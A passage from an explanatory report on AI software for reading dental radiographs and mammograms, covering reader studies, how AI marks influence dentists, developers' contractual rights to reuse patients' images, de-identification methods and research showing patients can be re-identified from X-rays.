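In the 2023 study, 94 of the 330 images in each set showed decay. Each dentist read half the images with AI and half without, waited four weeks to reduce the effect of memory, and then swapped the halves. The software helped much less with decay beside existing fillings on bitewings, where sensitivity rose from 51.2 to 55.8 per cent. A later version for children aged 4 to 11 raised the sensitivity of 20 dentists by 11.8 percentage points and lowered their specificity by 1.1 points, according to Innolitics.

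Overjet also tested the 2023 software without dentists, on 1,293 bitewings and 1,314 periapicals. The software found 76.6 per cent of the decay on the bitewings, close to the 78.5 per cent that dentists found with its help on a different set of images. The radiographs in the test without dentists came from nine manufacturers' sensors, whereas the first clearance covered sensors from only two. A developer that wants to sell to practices with other equipment therefore has a reason to seek radiographs from those practices.

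Pearl used 2,010 images, 370 of which contained decay. It scored dentists on marking decay in the right place, with a penalty for false marks. The score for decay rose from 0.740 to 0.758, a small but statistically significant gain, according to Innolitics. About two thirds of the dentists found more of the decay. Every dentist found more of the root-tip lesions, but only 36 per cent made fewer false marks per image when looking for them.

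The FDA does not always require a new reader study. According to Innolitics, Pearl supported a later product, Second Opinion CC, by testing the software alone to show it was not meaningfully worse than a comparator. The FDA cleared it in January 2025. Pearl did run a reader study for Second Opinion Panoramic, which the FDA cleared in November 2025. In that study, dentists' scores for locating root-tip lesions rose by 0.07.

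All these studies use stored images, whether dentists or the software alone read them. They do not follow patients to see whether a marked tooth needed treatment or an unmarked one later decayed.

Some academic tests are much smaller. *Development and Validation of AI Algorithms for Dental Radiography Interpretation* (Tatarina, Dikova and colleagues, 2026) reported that its model was more sensitive than human experts, at 87 per cent compared with 79 per cent. These figures come from 33 correct answers out of 38 for the model and 27 out of 34 for the experts, so chance could easily explain the difference. The different totals also show that the model and the experts did not read the same set of images, although the methods section describes the sets as the same.

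Newer systems take more work to test because they perform more tasks. DentVLM, a model that answers questions about dental images, came close to specialist level across seven types of image, according to Hygienetown's *Dental AI Model Nears Specialist-Level Accuracy Across Seven Imaging Types* (2026). Its developers used 110,447 images and designed it for 36 diagnostic tasks. A reference standard for decay can be used to check only one of those tasks.

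### How AI marks influence dentists

In October 2026, *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) drew attention to a randomised experiment published in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*. Researchers asked 60 dental school teachers and 62 students to look for furcation defects, areas of bone loss where the roots of a back tooth divide. Of these participants, 41 had no AI help, 40 saw AI marks on the image, and 41 received written AI recommendations. Accuracy was 87.8 per cent without AI, 84.0 with marks and 84.4 with text.

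These differences were not statistically significant, so the word "degrade" in Yesil's title overstates the overall result. However, on certain difficult teeth, students who saw the marks agreed with incorrect AI recommendations significantly more often. Teachers who saw the marks reported less confidence afterwards than students did. The participants worked on prepared cases, so the experiment does not show how often such mistakes would reach a patient.

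Furcation defects are also especially hard for the software to detect. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a systematic review, describes a model with an F1 score of 0.88 for ordinary bone loss but only 0.40 for furcation defects. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of marks that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Roots and bone hide these defects on a flat image, and few training images contain them. The review advises dentists to keep checking for furcation defects in the mouth. The October result is therefore a poor guide to how dentists would perform with a better tool for detecting decay.

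Other researchers have found a similar influence in decay detection, though. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, 21 students and dentists looked for early decay between teeth. With AI, their judgements moved closer to the software's, but accuracy did not change significantly in the more experienced groups. Participants' confidence rose even when they were wrong, which is a risk in practice because a dentist who feels sure of a wrong answer has less reason to check it.

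Pul and colleagues randomly assigned which radiographs each of 30 dentists read with AI. With AI, sensitivity rose from 44.0 to 49.1 per cent among the 17 dentists with up to ten years' experience, but fell from 50.8 to 41.4 per cent among the seven with more than fifteen years. Seven dentists are too few to establish that AI harms experts' performance, but these seven found at least as large a share of lesions without AI as the junior dentists did with it.

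*Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists* also reports a benefit for less experienced dentists, who found more decay without losing specificity. This is compatible with the students' mistakes on furcation defects. People with less experience seem to follow the software more readily, so both its correct findings and its errors affect their diagnoses more.

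Using AI in training may not prevent this. *Artificial Intelligence in Dental Education*, a separate scoping review, describes a Danish trial in which researchers randomly assigned 74 students to practise with or without the AssistDent software. In the first session, students with AI correctly identified 42 per cent of early decay, compared with 48 per cent for students without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second session without AI, the groups did equally well.

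Hiding the AI's marks from the dentist can limit the influence of wrong ones. *AI-initiated second opinions* proposes that the dentist decide first, without seeing the AI's answer. If the two disagree, the software prompts a second dentist to look at the radiograph. This keeps the final decision with people who have not seen the AI's marks, but it takes up another dentist's time, and a small practice may not have a second dentist.

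### Missed decay and unnecessary treatment

Overjet's 2023 results suggest that AI helps dentists find decay they would otherwise miss, at least on test images. The small fall in specificity also matters because most tooth surfaces are healthy. If the study's percentages apply to each surface, dentists examining 10,000 surfaces on bitewings, 300 of them decayed, would find about 42 more decayed surfaces with AI and wrongly mark about 39 more healthy ones. If only 100 surfaces were decayed, they would find 14 more and wrongly mark 40 more. The benefit depends heavily on how much decay the patients have.

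The reference standard makes both numbers uncertain. Some of the false alarms may be real decay that the panel missed. Some of the correctly marked decay may not need a filling, since dentists can often treat decay confined to the enamel with fluoride and watch whether it grows. Overjet's software produced a larger gain for enamel decay, from 61.8 to 77.6 per cent, than for deeper decay in the dentin, from 68.5 to 79.9 per cent. Finding early decay is useful if it leads to prevention, but it could do harm if it leads to drilling, which permanently removes part of the tooth.

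Few researchers have measured how AI affects dentists' treatment decisions. Pul and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Mertens and colleagues in which AI for decay led dentists to plan more invasive treatment. In their own trial of root-tip software, false positives fell from 746 without AI to 345 with it. Dentists recommended invasive treatment in 26.8 per cent of cases with AI and 29.0 per cent without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two trials need not conflict, because decay software tends to add findings, whereas the root-tip software reduced them. Falk Schwendicke, one of the paper's four authors, co-founded the company that makes the root-tip software, although the paper describes the work as independent of that role.

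The marks can also influence the patient. Overjet (2026) promotes its coloured images as a way to raise "case acceptance", the share of patients who agree to the treatment a dentist recommends. One dentist on its website reports that acceptance rates "skyrocket". This helps patients who would otherwise refuse treatment they need. But a coloured outline can look just as convincing around a healthy surface, and a practice paid for each filling has a financial reason not to question the outline.

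The evidence that AI helps dentists find more decay is stronger than the evidence that it makes patients healthier. There is less direct evidence that it leads to unnecessary treatment, but the trial by Mertens and colleagues gives reason to take that risk seriously. The risk depends largely on whether dentists treat the software's marks as diagnoses or as reasons to look again. The second approach fits the conditions of Overjet's clearance, under which dentists should not rely on the software alone but also use the patient's history and an examination of the mouth.

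### Use in British practices and professional standards

Most dental professionals in Britain still don't use AI for radiographs. The Dental Defence Union, which supports dental professionals in legal and ethical matters, surveyed 242 of them, according to *More than half of dental professionals using AI despite concerns* (2026). More than half used AI, but mostly for chatbots and automatic note-taking. Only 11.3 per cent of respondents, or about 27 people, used clinical decision support such as AI for radiographs.

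Inaccurate results were the most common concern, named by 42.8 per cent of respondents, while 9.3 per cent named confidentiality and data protection. Yet 36 per cent wanted guidance on confidentiality, including many who had not named it as their concern. Of those who answered a question about workplace rules, 58.2 per cent had no restrictions or guidance on AI. In such a practice, one dentist may decide whether to connect a tool that sends out patients' images. The survey is small, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

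Professional bodies have begun to address the quality of the tools. The General Dental Council, which regulates British dentists, regards the introduction of AI into dental education as a patient safety issue, according to Healthcare Today's *AI in dental education needs safeguards* (2026). The American Association of Endodontists' *AI-Powered Clinical Decision Support Tools in Endodontic Education* urges caution because a tool's output depends on its training, which users cannot always inspect.

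*Preparing the Next Generation of Clinicians for Practice* (2022) notes that the American Dental Association's informatics committee released a white paper on AI for comment. The association has since published a standard for validation data sets, which covers how to collect and annotate the images. A common annotation method would make products easier to compare, but labels based on dentists' agreement would still not be clinically verified.

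Schwendicke, Krois and Singh (2023), in *FG-AI4H Topic Description Document for the Topic group on dental diagnostics*, go further and call for standardised benchmarking, in which different models are given the same test. Their document, published by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, is not binding. Schwendicke and colleagues expect models' scores to fall at first, because developers have largely tested their models on data similar to the training data. A developer may therefore be reluctant to volunteer for such a test while its competitors still advertise higher scores.

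### Comparison with breast screening

The evidence for dental AI is much weaker than for AI in breast screening. The MASAI trial randomised more than 100,000 women and counted the cancers that appeared after a clear result. The largest dental experiment described here had 122 participants, who worked on prepared cases. For gum disease, *Stakeholder-Reported Requirements for Future Artificial Intelligence Decision Support in Periodontal Care* reports no prospective clinical study in which AI improved diagnosis in routine practice. A missed cavity is usually less serious than a missed cancer, so a dentist might reasonably accept less evidence. But dental disease is so common that even a small rise in unnecessary fillings would affect many people.

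Better dental trials would need more information about each patient. Researchers would have to link each radiograph to what the dentist found on opening the tooth, and follow untreated teeth for years to see which decayed. Those records are spread across many practices, and linking them would require a code for each patient that stays the same across visits. Researchers can avoid this work by using stored radiographs alone, often without asking the patients. In the multicentre study of early-career dentists, the dentists gave written consent, but the ethics committee at Peking University waived consent for the patients whose radiographs were read because it judged the risk minimal.

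## How patients' images reach private developers

When a clinic sends an image to an AI tool on the developer's servers, the contract may let the developer reuse the copy for its own purposes. Images also reach developers through research collections, companies that own both clinics and AI products, dental chains, and insurers. Sometimes staff upload patient data without permission. There is evidence that developers reused data from some of these routes, but for others there is only a contract that permits reuse.

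### From the X-ray machine to the developer

Kheiron Medical Technologies, a London company, developed Mia, software that looks for signs of cancer on mammograms. Kheiron's *Privacy policy*, as posted online in January 2025, describes how images reach Mia. The hospital installs a program called the Gateway on its own computers. When the Gateway detects a new mammogram, it makes a copy, removes details that Mia does not need, and replaces everything that identifies the woman with a random code. It sends this copy to Mia, which runs on Amazon and Microsoft servers. Mia returns its result under the same code, and the Gateway adds it to the woman's record for hospital staff to review.

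Kheiron's part in her care ends there, but it keeps the coded copy until its contract with the hospital ends. The listed purposes also include training Mia and testing it for regulators. Kheiron cites medical diagnosis as its legal ground for the reading itself, but public interest in public health for training and testing. Six outside organisations process coded data on its behalf, including Amazon, Microsoft, a statistics consultancy and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

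The copy is pseudonymised rather than anonymised because the Gateway can still match the code to the patient. Kheiron says it cannot. Pseudonymisation hides the woman's identity from the company but makes her legal rights harder to exercise. If she asks Kheiron to delete her mammogram, the company cannot tell which one is hers, or whether it ever had one. Kheiron advises patients to ask their hospital first.

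A bitewing may pass through two companies. If an American practice uses Planet DDS's online imaging software, the software stores the bitewing in a US data centre. The practice still owns the image under Planet DDS's *Software-as-a-Service Agreement*. According to Planet DDS's *Pearl AI Overview*, the dental AI company Pearl has built its tool into this software, where it marks decay in pink on bitewings and periapicals of patients aged 12 or over. Pearl then holds patient data too, and under its *General Privacy Policy* (2023) it keeps personal information "for as long as necessary" for the original purpose, and longer if tax, legal or other obligations require it.

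| Copy | Who holds it | Purpose | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mammogram | The screening unit | The woman's care | At least eight years in the NHS |
| Coded mammogram | Kheiron, on Amazon or Microsoft servers | Reading it, then training and testing Mia | Until the hospital's contract ends |
| Original bitewing | The dental practice, on Planet DDS servers | The patient's care | As long as record-keeping rules require |
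| Bitewing for AI reading | Pearl | Marking decay and other findings | "As long as necessary" |

Pearl uses data centres in Dublin for practices in the European Union and Britain. Its privacy policy states that personal information from these places never goes to the United States, but Pearl's *Patient Data Privacy & Protection*, written for European customers, describes extra legal protection for the "unlikely event" that such data does pass through Pearl's American data centres.

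### What the contracts allow

Developers' terms differ widely on what happens after the software reads an image. Lunit's *Vendor Master License and Services Agreement* (2026) and DeepHealth's *End User License Agreement* (2026) both cover software for breast images. VideaHealth's *Business Associate Agreement* is a dental contract of the kind US privacy law requires when a company handles patient information for a practice.

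| Developer | Images | Reuse under its terms | Time limit on reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | Breast | Research, education and product development with de-identified data | None |
| DeepHealth | Breast | Training models, research and commercial use of "Derived Data" | None stated |
| Kheiron | Breast | Training and testing Mia with coded data | End of the hospital's contract |
| VideaHealth | Dental | De-identifying patient data, with no list of later uses | None stated |
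| Pearl | Dental | "Improving" its service, with no mention of training on radiographs | "As long as necessary" |
| Planet DDS | Dental | Statistics, benchmarks and reports from aggregated, de-identified data | None stated |

Of these companies, Kheiron comes closest to documenting reuse, because it lists training among its purposes for processing hospitals' images. It doesn't give the number of images or name the hospitals. The other terms describe what a company may do with images and don't show whether it has reused any.

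Lunit's customers keep ownership of their data but grant the company a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to use de-identified versions of it. The licence survives the end of the contract, so a clinic that leaves can require Lunit to return or destroy its confidential information but cannot withdraw de-identified mammograms that Lunit is already using to develop products.

The clinic also takes on much of the legal risk. It promises Lunit that it has all necessary patient consents, and agrees to compensate the company for claims by third parties arising from the clinic's data. The clinic might therefore have to pay if a patient sued Lunit over a mammogram, though Lunit accepts responsibility for claims caused by its own breach of the contract. Lunit caps its liability for breaches of confidentiality or data security at $3 million.

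DeepHealth's licence goes further and gives the company outright ownership of "Derived Data", defined as de-identified, anonymised or aggregated data "derived from the Customer's use of the Software". It is unclear whether this includes whole mammograms with the name removed or only by-products such as scores and usage statistics. An addendum for DeepHealth's cloud products, including its Breast Suite, suggests the narrower reading, because it commits DeepHealth to processing customers' data solely to provide the service and normally not storing it for longer than processing requires.

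The addendum takes priority over the main licence for cloud services. A clinic could therefore argue that DeepHealth is not allowed to keep copies of images sent for reading and use them for training. DeepHealth could reply that an image stops being customer data once the company has de-identified it. A clinic that cares about this would do better to settle it in writing before signing. Even then, DeepHealth reserves the right to change its terms at any time, with notice of material changes.

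Customers face tighter restrictions. They may not train their own models on the software's output without DeepHealth's written approval, and they must let the company review research results before publication. A hospital may therefore need permission to train a model on the output of software it helped to improve.

VideaHealth's agreement allows the company to de-identify patient information, which then "will no longer be considered PHI" (protected health information). When the contract ends, VideaHealth must return or destroy the protected information where feasible, except what it needs for management or legal duties. This requirement does not cover de-identified radiographs. The agreement does not specify what VideaHealth may do with them, so it does not prove that the company trains AI on them.

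Pearl's policy makes dentists "directly responsible to their patients" for the use and disclosure of health information. It also allows personal information to pass to a new owner if someone buys the company. Pearl advertises that it trained its main product on "the world's largest dental radiograph dataset", but doesn't name the source of the images. They could have come from customers, licensed collections or both. Planet DDS has the narrowest reuse clause of the three dental companies. The clause gives it a right to compile statistics and reports, which would be hard to read as permission to train a diagnostic model.

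### Why developers want customers' images

Customers' images add to the variety of machines and patients in a developer's training collection and let the developer check how its product performs after sale. Kheiron's stated reasons for using hospitals' images include better cancer detection and safety testing under medical device rules. Lunit mentions updating its density scores, risk models and advice on positioning the breast. Some of these features need data from more than one clinic. For example, a benchmark showing a clinic how well its staff position patients needs other clinics' figures for comparison.

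These reasons justify access to recent images better than they justify a perpetual licence. A developer might argue that it should keep the records behind an existing product, because it cannot easily remove an image from a trained model and may need to show a regulator which data it used. But this does not explain why it should be free to use a mammogram from 2026 in an unrelated product in 2040.

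AI software can sometimes read images without a copy leaving the clinic. Lunit and DeepHealth both offer software that runs on the customer's own computers. But Lunit's licence to reuse de-identified data also covers that software, so local installation limits the number of copies only if the clinic also controls what the developer may extract.

### OPTIMAM and its commercial users

Commercial reuse is much better documented for OPTIMAM, the database of NHS mammograms, which began with a different purpose. The Health Research Authority's *OPTIMAM Image Database* describes the first version as research into X-ray equipment. The team planned to add real or simulated tumours to images and learn how best to use digital machines in screening. The entry also allowed the team to share anonymised images with other researchers for agreed projects.

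In 2013 the team applied to the charity Cancer Research UK for further support. By then the central aim was a large database for developing AI, according to Cancer Research UK's *Speaking a thousand words* (2021). The first women whose images were collected had therefore contributed to research on X-ray machines before AI became the collection's main purpose.

According to RSNA's *OPTIMAM Mammography Image Database*, an ethics committee approved the OPTIMAM database, and each screening site formally agrees to contribute cases. Collection is then automatic. The Health Research Authority's 2024 entry lists over 8 million images from more than 660,000 women. Cancer Research Horizons (2025), the commercial arm of Cancer Research UK, offers companies about 7 million images from about 470,000 women. Its figures may be lower because not every case is ready to license.

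Besides the images, companies can request biopsy and surgery details, ethnicity and a measure of deprivation. OPTIMAM also affects what hospitals keep. Most NHS archives store only processed mammograms, which the machine has adjusted for viewing. Contributing sites make special arrangements to save the unprocessed versions, which they would otherwise discard, because researchers can use them to study the physics of imaging.

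Even so, the cases most useful for some purposes remain scarce. OPTIMAM has 2,860 ordinary two-dimensional cases with an interval cancer. Experts have marked the suspicious area on a mammogram taken before an interval cancer in only 83 cases. A developer training software to find cancers that radiologists missed would soon need more, which helps explain why companies also seek images from their own customers.

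According to Cancer Research UK, more than 40 academic and commercial groups were using OPTIMAM by 2021, including many of the leading medical AI companies. The charity quotes Kheiron's chief strategy officer, Sarah Kerruish, praising the team behind the database. So Kheiron had links to both a national collection and the hospitals that used Mia.

A company that wants access must describe its study in technical and plain language, list the data it needs and explain how patients might benefit. A steering committee reviews the application. Under Cancer Research Horizons' published terms, the company may use the data only for the approved purpose, typically for three years. The terms also allow other companies to license the same images. The company receives the data through Google's cloud storage. It generally owns any intellectual property it creates, which would normally include a trained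 model. The company loses access to the mammograms when the licence ends but can keep selling the product.

These terms protect patients better than Lunit's open-ended licence because people outside the company review each purpose and access has an end date. But the company still receives copies of the images. Most images in a Cambridge database stay there. According to the Health Research Authority's *Extension of the CC-MEDIA database*, companies apply to have their algorithms developed or tested in Cambridge with research staff from the university and hospital. The companies may receive part of the de-identified data only in "strictly controlled circumstances".

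### Clinics and developers under one owner

A company that owns both clinics and an AI developer has less need to negotiate with outsiders for patients' images. RadNet, whose AI subsidiary is DeepHealth, is the largest owner of fixed imaging centres in the United States, with more than 370 around the start of 2024. The Hospitalist reported that RadNet's radiologists used two AI programs on screening mammograms as standard. Patients could pay $40 for two more, which marked suspicious areas and could trigger a review by a second radiologist. About 35 per cent of patients had enrolled.

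RadNet announced that its practices had found cancer earlier in more than 400 women because of the AI. To produce such a figure, someone has to review patients' results and judge what would have happened without the software. That review is a secondary use of patient data, and its result helps RadNet promote a service it sells. The figure does not show whether DeepHealth also trained its models on the same women's mammograms. Doing so would be easier under common ownership, because one group holds the images, the later diagnoses and the software. RadNet's clinics may also have less reason than an independent clinic to bargain over what the developer can keep, because they belong to the company that would benefit.

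Who owns the developer may also matter to other clinics. DeepHealth's licence defines the company as including its affiliates, meaning any business that controls it or that it controls. On a plain reading, this gives DeepHealth's owner, RadNet, a share in the rights over "Derived Data". An independent imaging centre that buys DeepHealth's software could therefore be supplying data to a group that competes with it for patients.

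A developer can also get closer to new images by buying another company. In 2024 the South Korean developer Lunit bought Volpara, a New Zealand company whose software measures breast density and which had customers in many clinics. Lunit's American contract still links to Volpara's old privacy page. It also gives Lunit's affiliates rights over de-identified data. Either side may transfer the contract in a merger or sale without the other's consent, so a future buyer of Lunit could take over those rights.

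None of this shows that Lunit has trained a cancer detector on mammograms from Volpara's customers. Whether it could use images that Volpara collected before the sale would depend partly on Volpara's earlier contracts. Related companies have shared other kinds of images for AI development. The Australian clinic chain I-MED, for example, supplied chest X-rays to Annalise.ai, an AI company it had helped set up.

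### Dental chains and insurers

A dental chain can bring dozens of practices under one agreement. Pearl lists Coast Dental, with 88 practices, and DECA Dental Group among the American chains that have made it their exclusive AI partner. These deals indicate that the chains use Pearl's software, but the announcements do not describe the contracts that determine whether Pearl may also train on their patients' radiographs.

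When a practice adopts an AI tool, the developer may process images taken before the practice hired it, as well as new ones. When a practice joins Overjet, the software analyses 12 months of the practice's past patient images, according to Overjet's *AI Built for Dentists*. At the Jefferson Dental & Orthodontics chain, Overjet compares 18 months of radiographs with treatment plans to find patients who may need fillings or treatment for gum disease.

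Whether this documented processing of old images counts as secondary use depends on what the practice does with the results. The analysis serves the patient if the software finds decay that the dentist missed and the practice calls the patient back, but not if managers use the same results to forecast income or compare dentists. There is a clear commercial interest in either case. Pearl advertises that a similar product, Practice Intelligence, can add up to about $432,000 a year per clinic.

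Slides that Overjet prepared for the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and medicine, provide firmer evidence of secondary use. The company presented a score for measuring oral health and data from 2,558 dental practices. Such a score could help show which areas need more dental care, but it is separate from the treatment of the people whose records went into it.

Overjet co-founder Wardah Inam explained why stored radiographs are valuable to the company in MIT EECS's *Taking the guesswork out of dental care with artificial intelligence*. Inam said radiographs had been digital for some time but went unused because computers could not read them. Once software turns them into data, a company can compare practices and look for treatment that dentists overlooked.

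Images can also reach developers through insurers, which can use AI to help check the radiographs that dentists send with claims. MIT News reported that by June 2022 Overjet had analysed tens of millions of X-rays and was working with insurers that represented more than 75 million patients. The 75 million figure counts the insurers' customers, not the people whose radiographs Overjet had seen, and it does not show that Overjet trained its models on images from claims.

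Radiographs held by dental insurers would be useful for training AI. An insurer receives claims from every dentist a patient visits while covered, so its records may show whether a tooth that looked healthy later needed a filling, whereas a single practice loses track of a patient who moves away. Patients also have less control over images sent to insurers. Someone who chooses a dentist because the practice uses no AI may still have a radiograph read by software after it reaches the insurer.

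Overjet sells to insurers and also helps dental practices submit claims. It could therefore receive the same bitewing twice, from the dentist and from the insurer, under two different contracts. Even if the insurer followed the American Dental Association's advice and deleted its copy within 30 days of settling the claim, Overjet could still have the copy from the practice.

### Data uploaded without permission

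On 5 November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school and health system in New York, announced that people had entered patient information into AI tools for radiology research without patients' permission and in breach of its privacy policies. The data came from Weill Cornell Imaging at NewYork-Presbyterian and from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital. Weill Cornell had learned of the incident on 6 September (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*).

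| Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|
| Medical record numbers | Names |
| Accession numbers, which the hospital uses to identify images | Addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses |
| Dates and times of service | Social Security numbers |
| Names of facilities and healthcare providers | Financial details |
| Diagnoses, treatment plans, procedures and other medical information | |

The data lacks names, but anyone with access to the hospital's records could use a medical record number to find the patient, so it is pseudonymised at best, not de-identified. Stempniak lists information about radiological examinations but does not mention the images or specify whether any of the examinations were mammograms. Weill Cornell found no sign of misuse or unauthorised access. It suspended the research, asked for the deletion of all the data involved and gave staff more training.

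Under most of the commercial terms above, the clinic, not the patient, agrees to the reuse of de-identified data, so the lack of patients' permission described in the notice is not very unusual. Weill Cornell's case differed because the institution had not authorised the transfer and the data still included record numbers. A hospital that signs a contract can set limits before any data leaves, but after an unauthorised upload it has to find out which data was uploaded and ask for it back.

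Two other American institutions reported similar incidents in 2026, though neither incident is known to involve breast or dental images. Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026). In California, Loma Linda University Health (2026) disclosed that a file from a study approved by an ethics board had been sent to an outside AI platform by mistake on 25 May. The file may have included record numbers, dates of birth and limited details of orthopaedic care.

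## De-identifying images and re-identifying patients

Removing names is not enough to de-identify an image, as the record numbers at Weill Cornell showed. Doing it properly takes several steps, each for a different kind of detail. The usual steps leave the picture of the body unchanged, and software can sometimes recognise a patient from that picture alone.

### Removing the details around the picture

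A hospital that wants to send a mammogram to a developer can start by clearing the DICOM fields that identify the patient. This works well for fields that always hold the same kind of information, but less well for free text, because someone may have typed a name into a comments box. All the metadata in *VinDr-Mammo* (2022), a public collection of mammograms, was checked by hand.

An X-ray image can reveal which machine took it, even after the fields describing the machine have been cleared. *DeepMammo* describes a model that learned to identify which of seven mammography machines took an image, using only the image, with 98 per cent accuracy. Its developers wanted to detect fake mammograms, but knowing the machine could also reveal the clinic and so shorten the list of possible patients. An outsider would first need other mammograms known to come from each machine.

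The hospital then replaces the woman's patient number, usually by hashing it, which turns it into a random-looking string of characters. The same number always gives the same string, so the developer can still tell which mammograms belong to the same woman. Nobody can calculate the number directly from the string, but anyone who knows the hash function can hash every possible number and look for the string that matches. An NHS number has ten digits, and the last is a check digit, so there are at most a billion valid numbers. A modern graphics card can run a common hash function on all of them in seconds. The hospital can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, but whoever holds the key can still link each string to a patient, so the data is pseudonymised.

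Dates are harder to disguise without damaging the data. If the hospital shifts all the woman's dates by the same random number of days, a researcher can still see that her cancer appeared 19 months after a clear mammogram. But someone who knows when she had her appointments could look for a record with the same gaps between dates. Shifting each date separately removes that pattern, but researchers can then no longer tell an interval cancer from one found at the next screening.

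Rare values can identify a person even without a name, so the hospital groups them. An age of 103 might become "90 or over". *CSAW-M* (2021), which describes a collection of about 10,000 Swedish mammograms, reduced the size of each tumour to one of two categories. A combination of ordinary details can also identify someone. A hospital can therefore aim for k-anonymity, in which every record shares its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. If k is 10, someone who knows those details has at most a 1 in 10 chance of picking the right record. The protection weakens if that person knows something more about the patient, such as the month of an operation. And if all ten women with matching records have cancer, that person learns the patient's diagnosis without knowing which record is hers.

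Finally, the hospital has to remove any text the machine printed into the image. Software can find and cover most of it, but mistakes are easy to make. In 2017, Google and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) cancelled the release of 100,000 chest X-rays two days before publication because the images still contained personal information, according to *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* (Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues, 2021). For *VinDr-Mammo*, people checked every mammogram to make sure no text about the patient remained. This is practical for a small collection, but at five seconds an image, checking 30 million images would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

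### The I-MED case

I-MED, Australia's largest medical imaging company, used all these methods on patient data that it gave to an AI developer. I-MED runs 250 clinics and performs more than 6 million procedures a year. In September 2024 the news site Crikey reported that I-MED had supplied patients' scans to train the products of Annalise.ai, then a joint venture between I-MED and the AI company Harrison.ai. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), began inquiries the next day and published its report on 31 July 2025.

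Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED shared fewer than 30 million studies with Annalise.ai, along with a similar number of written reports. A study is one complete imaging session and can contain several images. I-MED did not tell the patients or ask for their consent. It argued that it did not need to because the data was no longer personal information.

The data included X-rays, CT scans and ultrasound scans. The OAIC does not list mammograms among them, but the venture's launch announcement said it would develop tools for mammography, among other areas. The case shows how a company might prepare mammograms for a developer, but not that I-MED shared any.

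I-MED processed the data in six steps:

1. It separated the data for Annalise.ai from its underlying records.
2. It scanned the records with text-recognition software.
3. It used two hashing techniques to replace patient numbers, names, addresses and phone numbers.
4. It moved dates to random ones within a set number of years.
5. It combined certain details into large groups so that unusual patients would not stand out.
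6. It removed any text inside a scan or within 10 per cent of its edge.

The contract also barred Annalise.ai from doing anything that would make patients reasonably identifiable, and from disclosing or publishing the data for any purpose. Annalise.ai had to store the data in a secure environment and tell I-MED if it received personal information by mistake. It did receive such information in what the OAIC calls "a very small number" of cases. Annalise.ai reported them, and the companies deleted the material or de-identified it properly. The OAIC does not give the number, and its count could include only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

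OAIC staff also examined samples of the scans and other data and found nothing that identified a patient. Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, accepted that some risk of re-identification remained but judged it low enough that the data was no longer personal information under Australia's Privacy Act. She closed the inquiries without further action.

I-MED welcomed this outcome in its *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai* (2025) and quoted Kind's praise for its "good governance". It left out the same report's warning not to take the case as an endorsement of I-MED's practices or an assurance that it complies with the law in other respects. The OAIC said in a separate statement that it had not opened a formal investigation or compelled anyone to produce documents. Kind could still investigate I-MED later. The finding is therefore a regulator's judgement based on what the companies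 told and showed it, and carries less weight than a full investigation or a court ruling would.

The decision mattered because I-MED had few other ways to justify the transfer. The University of Melbourne's *An imaging company gave its patients' X-rays and CT scans* found no sign of consent and called it "a stretch" to say patients would have expected the disclosure. Another possible justification was an exception for public health research where asking for consent is impracticable. Medical device law set no rules on where developers get their data, according to officials' briefing for the health minister, *Unauthorised use of patient information to train artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024).

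The consumer group CHOICE was more critical. In *AI is increasingly invading our medical privacy*, it cited I-MED as a case in which the OAIC had allowed businesses to "surreptitiously harvest our data". Better de-identification would not resolve that complaint, which is mostly about the lack of consent. But I-MED's defence rested entirely on de-identification, so it matters whether the six steps were enough. The OAIC's report warns in general terms that someone could match de-identified data with another data set, but it does not discuss whether software could do this by comparing the anatomy in two scans.

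### Recognising patients from X-rays

Packhäuser and colleagues showed in 2021 that software could tell whether two chest X-rays came from the same person. They used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, in which the NIH had replaced names with numbers and covered personal details with black boxes. Their model turns each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance, then compares the two lists. During training, it learned to produce similar lists for images of the same person, even if the person's illness or position had changed.

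The researchers tested the model on 100,000 pairs of images from patients it had not seen. It recognised 46,434 of the 50,000 pairs that showed the same person, or 93 per cent. It wrongly matched 889 of the 50,000 pairs that showed different people, or 1.8 per cent. In a separate test, they used one X-ray to search for others of the same patient, and the closest match was correct more than 99 per cent of the time. One version of the model still recognised 86 per cent of pairs taken twelve years apart.

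The model relied mainly on the shape of the lungs and ribs. Shrinking the images from 1,024 to 224 pixels on each side gave little protection, since the closest match was still correct 98 per cent of the time. This is a reason to doubt how much *CSAW-M*'s reduced image size protects the women in it, though the result may not hold for mammograms.

Later models handle more kinds of image. In *Towards All-in-One Medical Image Re-Identification*, Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested one model on eleven collections of X-rays, CT and MRI scans, eye photographs and tissue slides. On chest X-rays from a collection not used in training, it ranked the right patient first in 91 per cent of searches. Given a chest X-ray, it could also find a CT scan of the same person with 87 per cent accuracy. An attacker who holds one type of image could therefore recognise a patient in a collection that contains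 only other types.

Re-identification becomes less accurate as the number of candidates grows. In *Few-Shot Fingerprinting Subject Re-Identification in 3D-MRI and 2D-X-Ray*, Alves, Gorgi Zadeh and colleagues reported that their model scored 99 per cent when choosing among 20 people, but about 90 per cent among 1,000. According to RSNA's *Patient Reidentification from Chest Radiographs*, a summary of another matching model, nobody has established how large a database that model could search reliably in forensic work.

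In *MirrorNet*, Simkó (2026) trained a model to turn a cross-sectional scan into a recognisable likeness of the patient. Simkó concludes that hospitals should treat medical scans as biometric data, like fingerprints, rather than as records they can anonymise. The model's average error per pixel was fairly low, but this does not measure how often a stranger could pick the patient out of a crowd. The experiment did not use mammograms or dental radiographs, so it only indirectly supports applying Simkó's conclusion to them.

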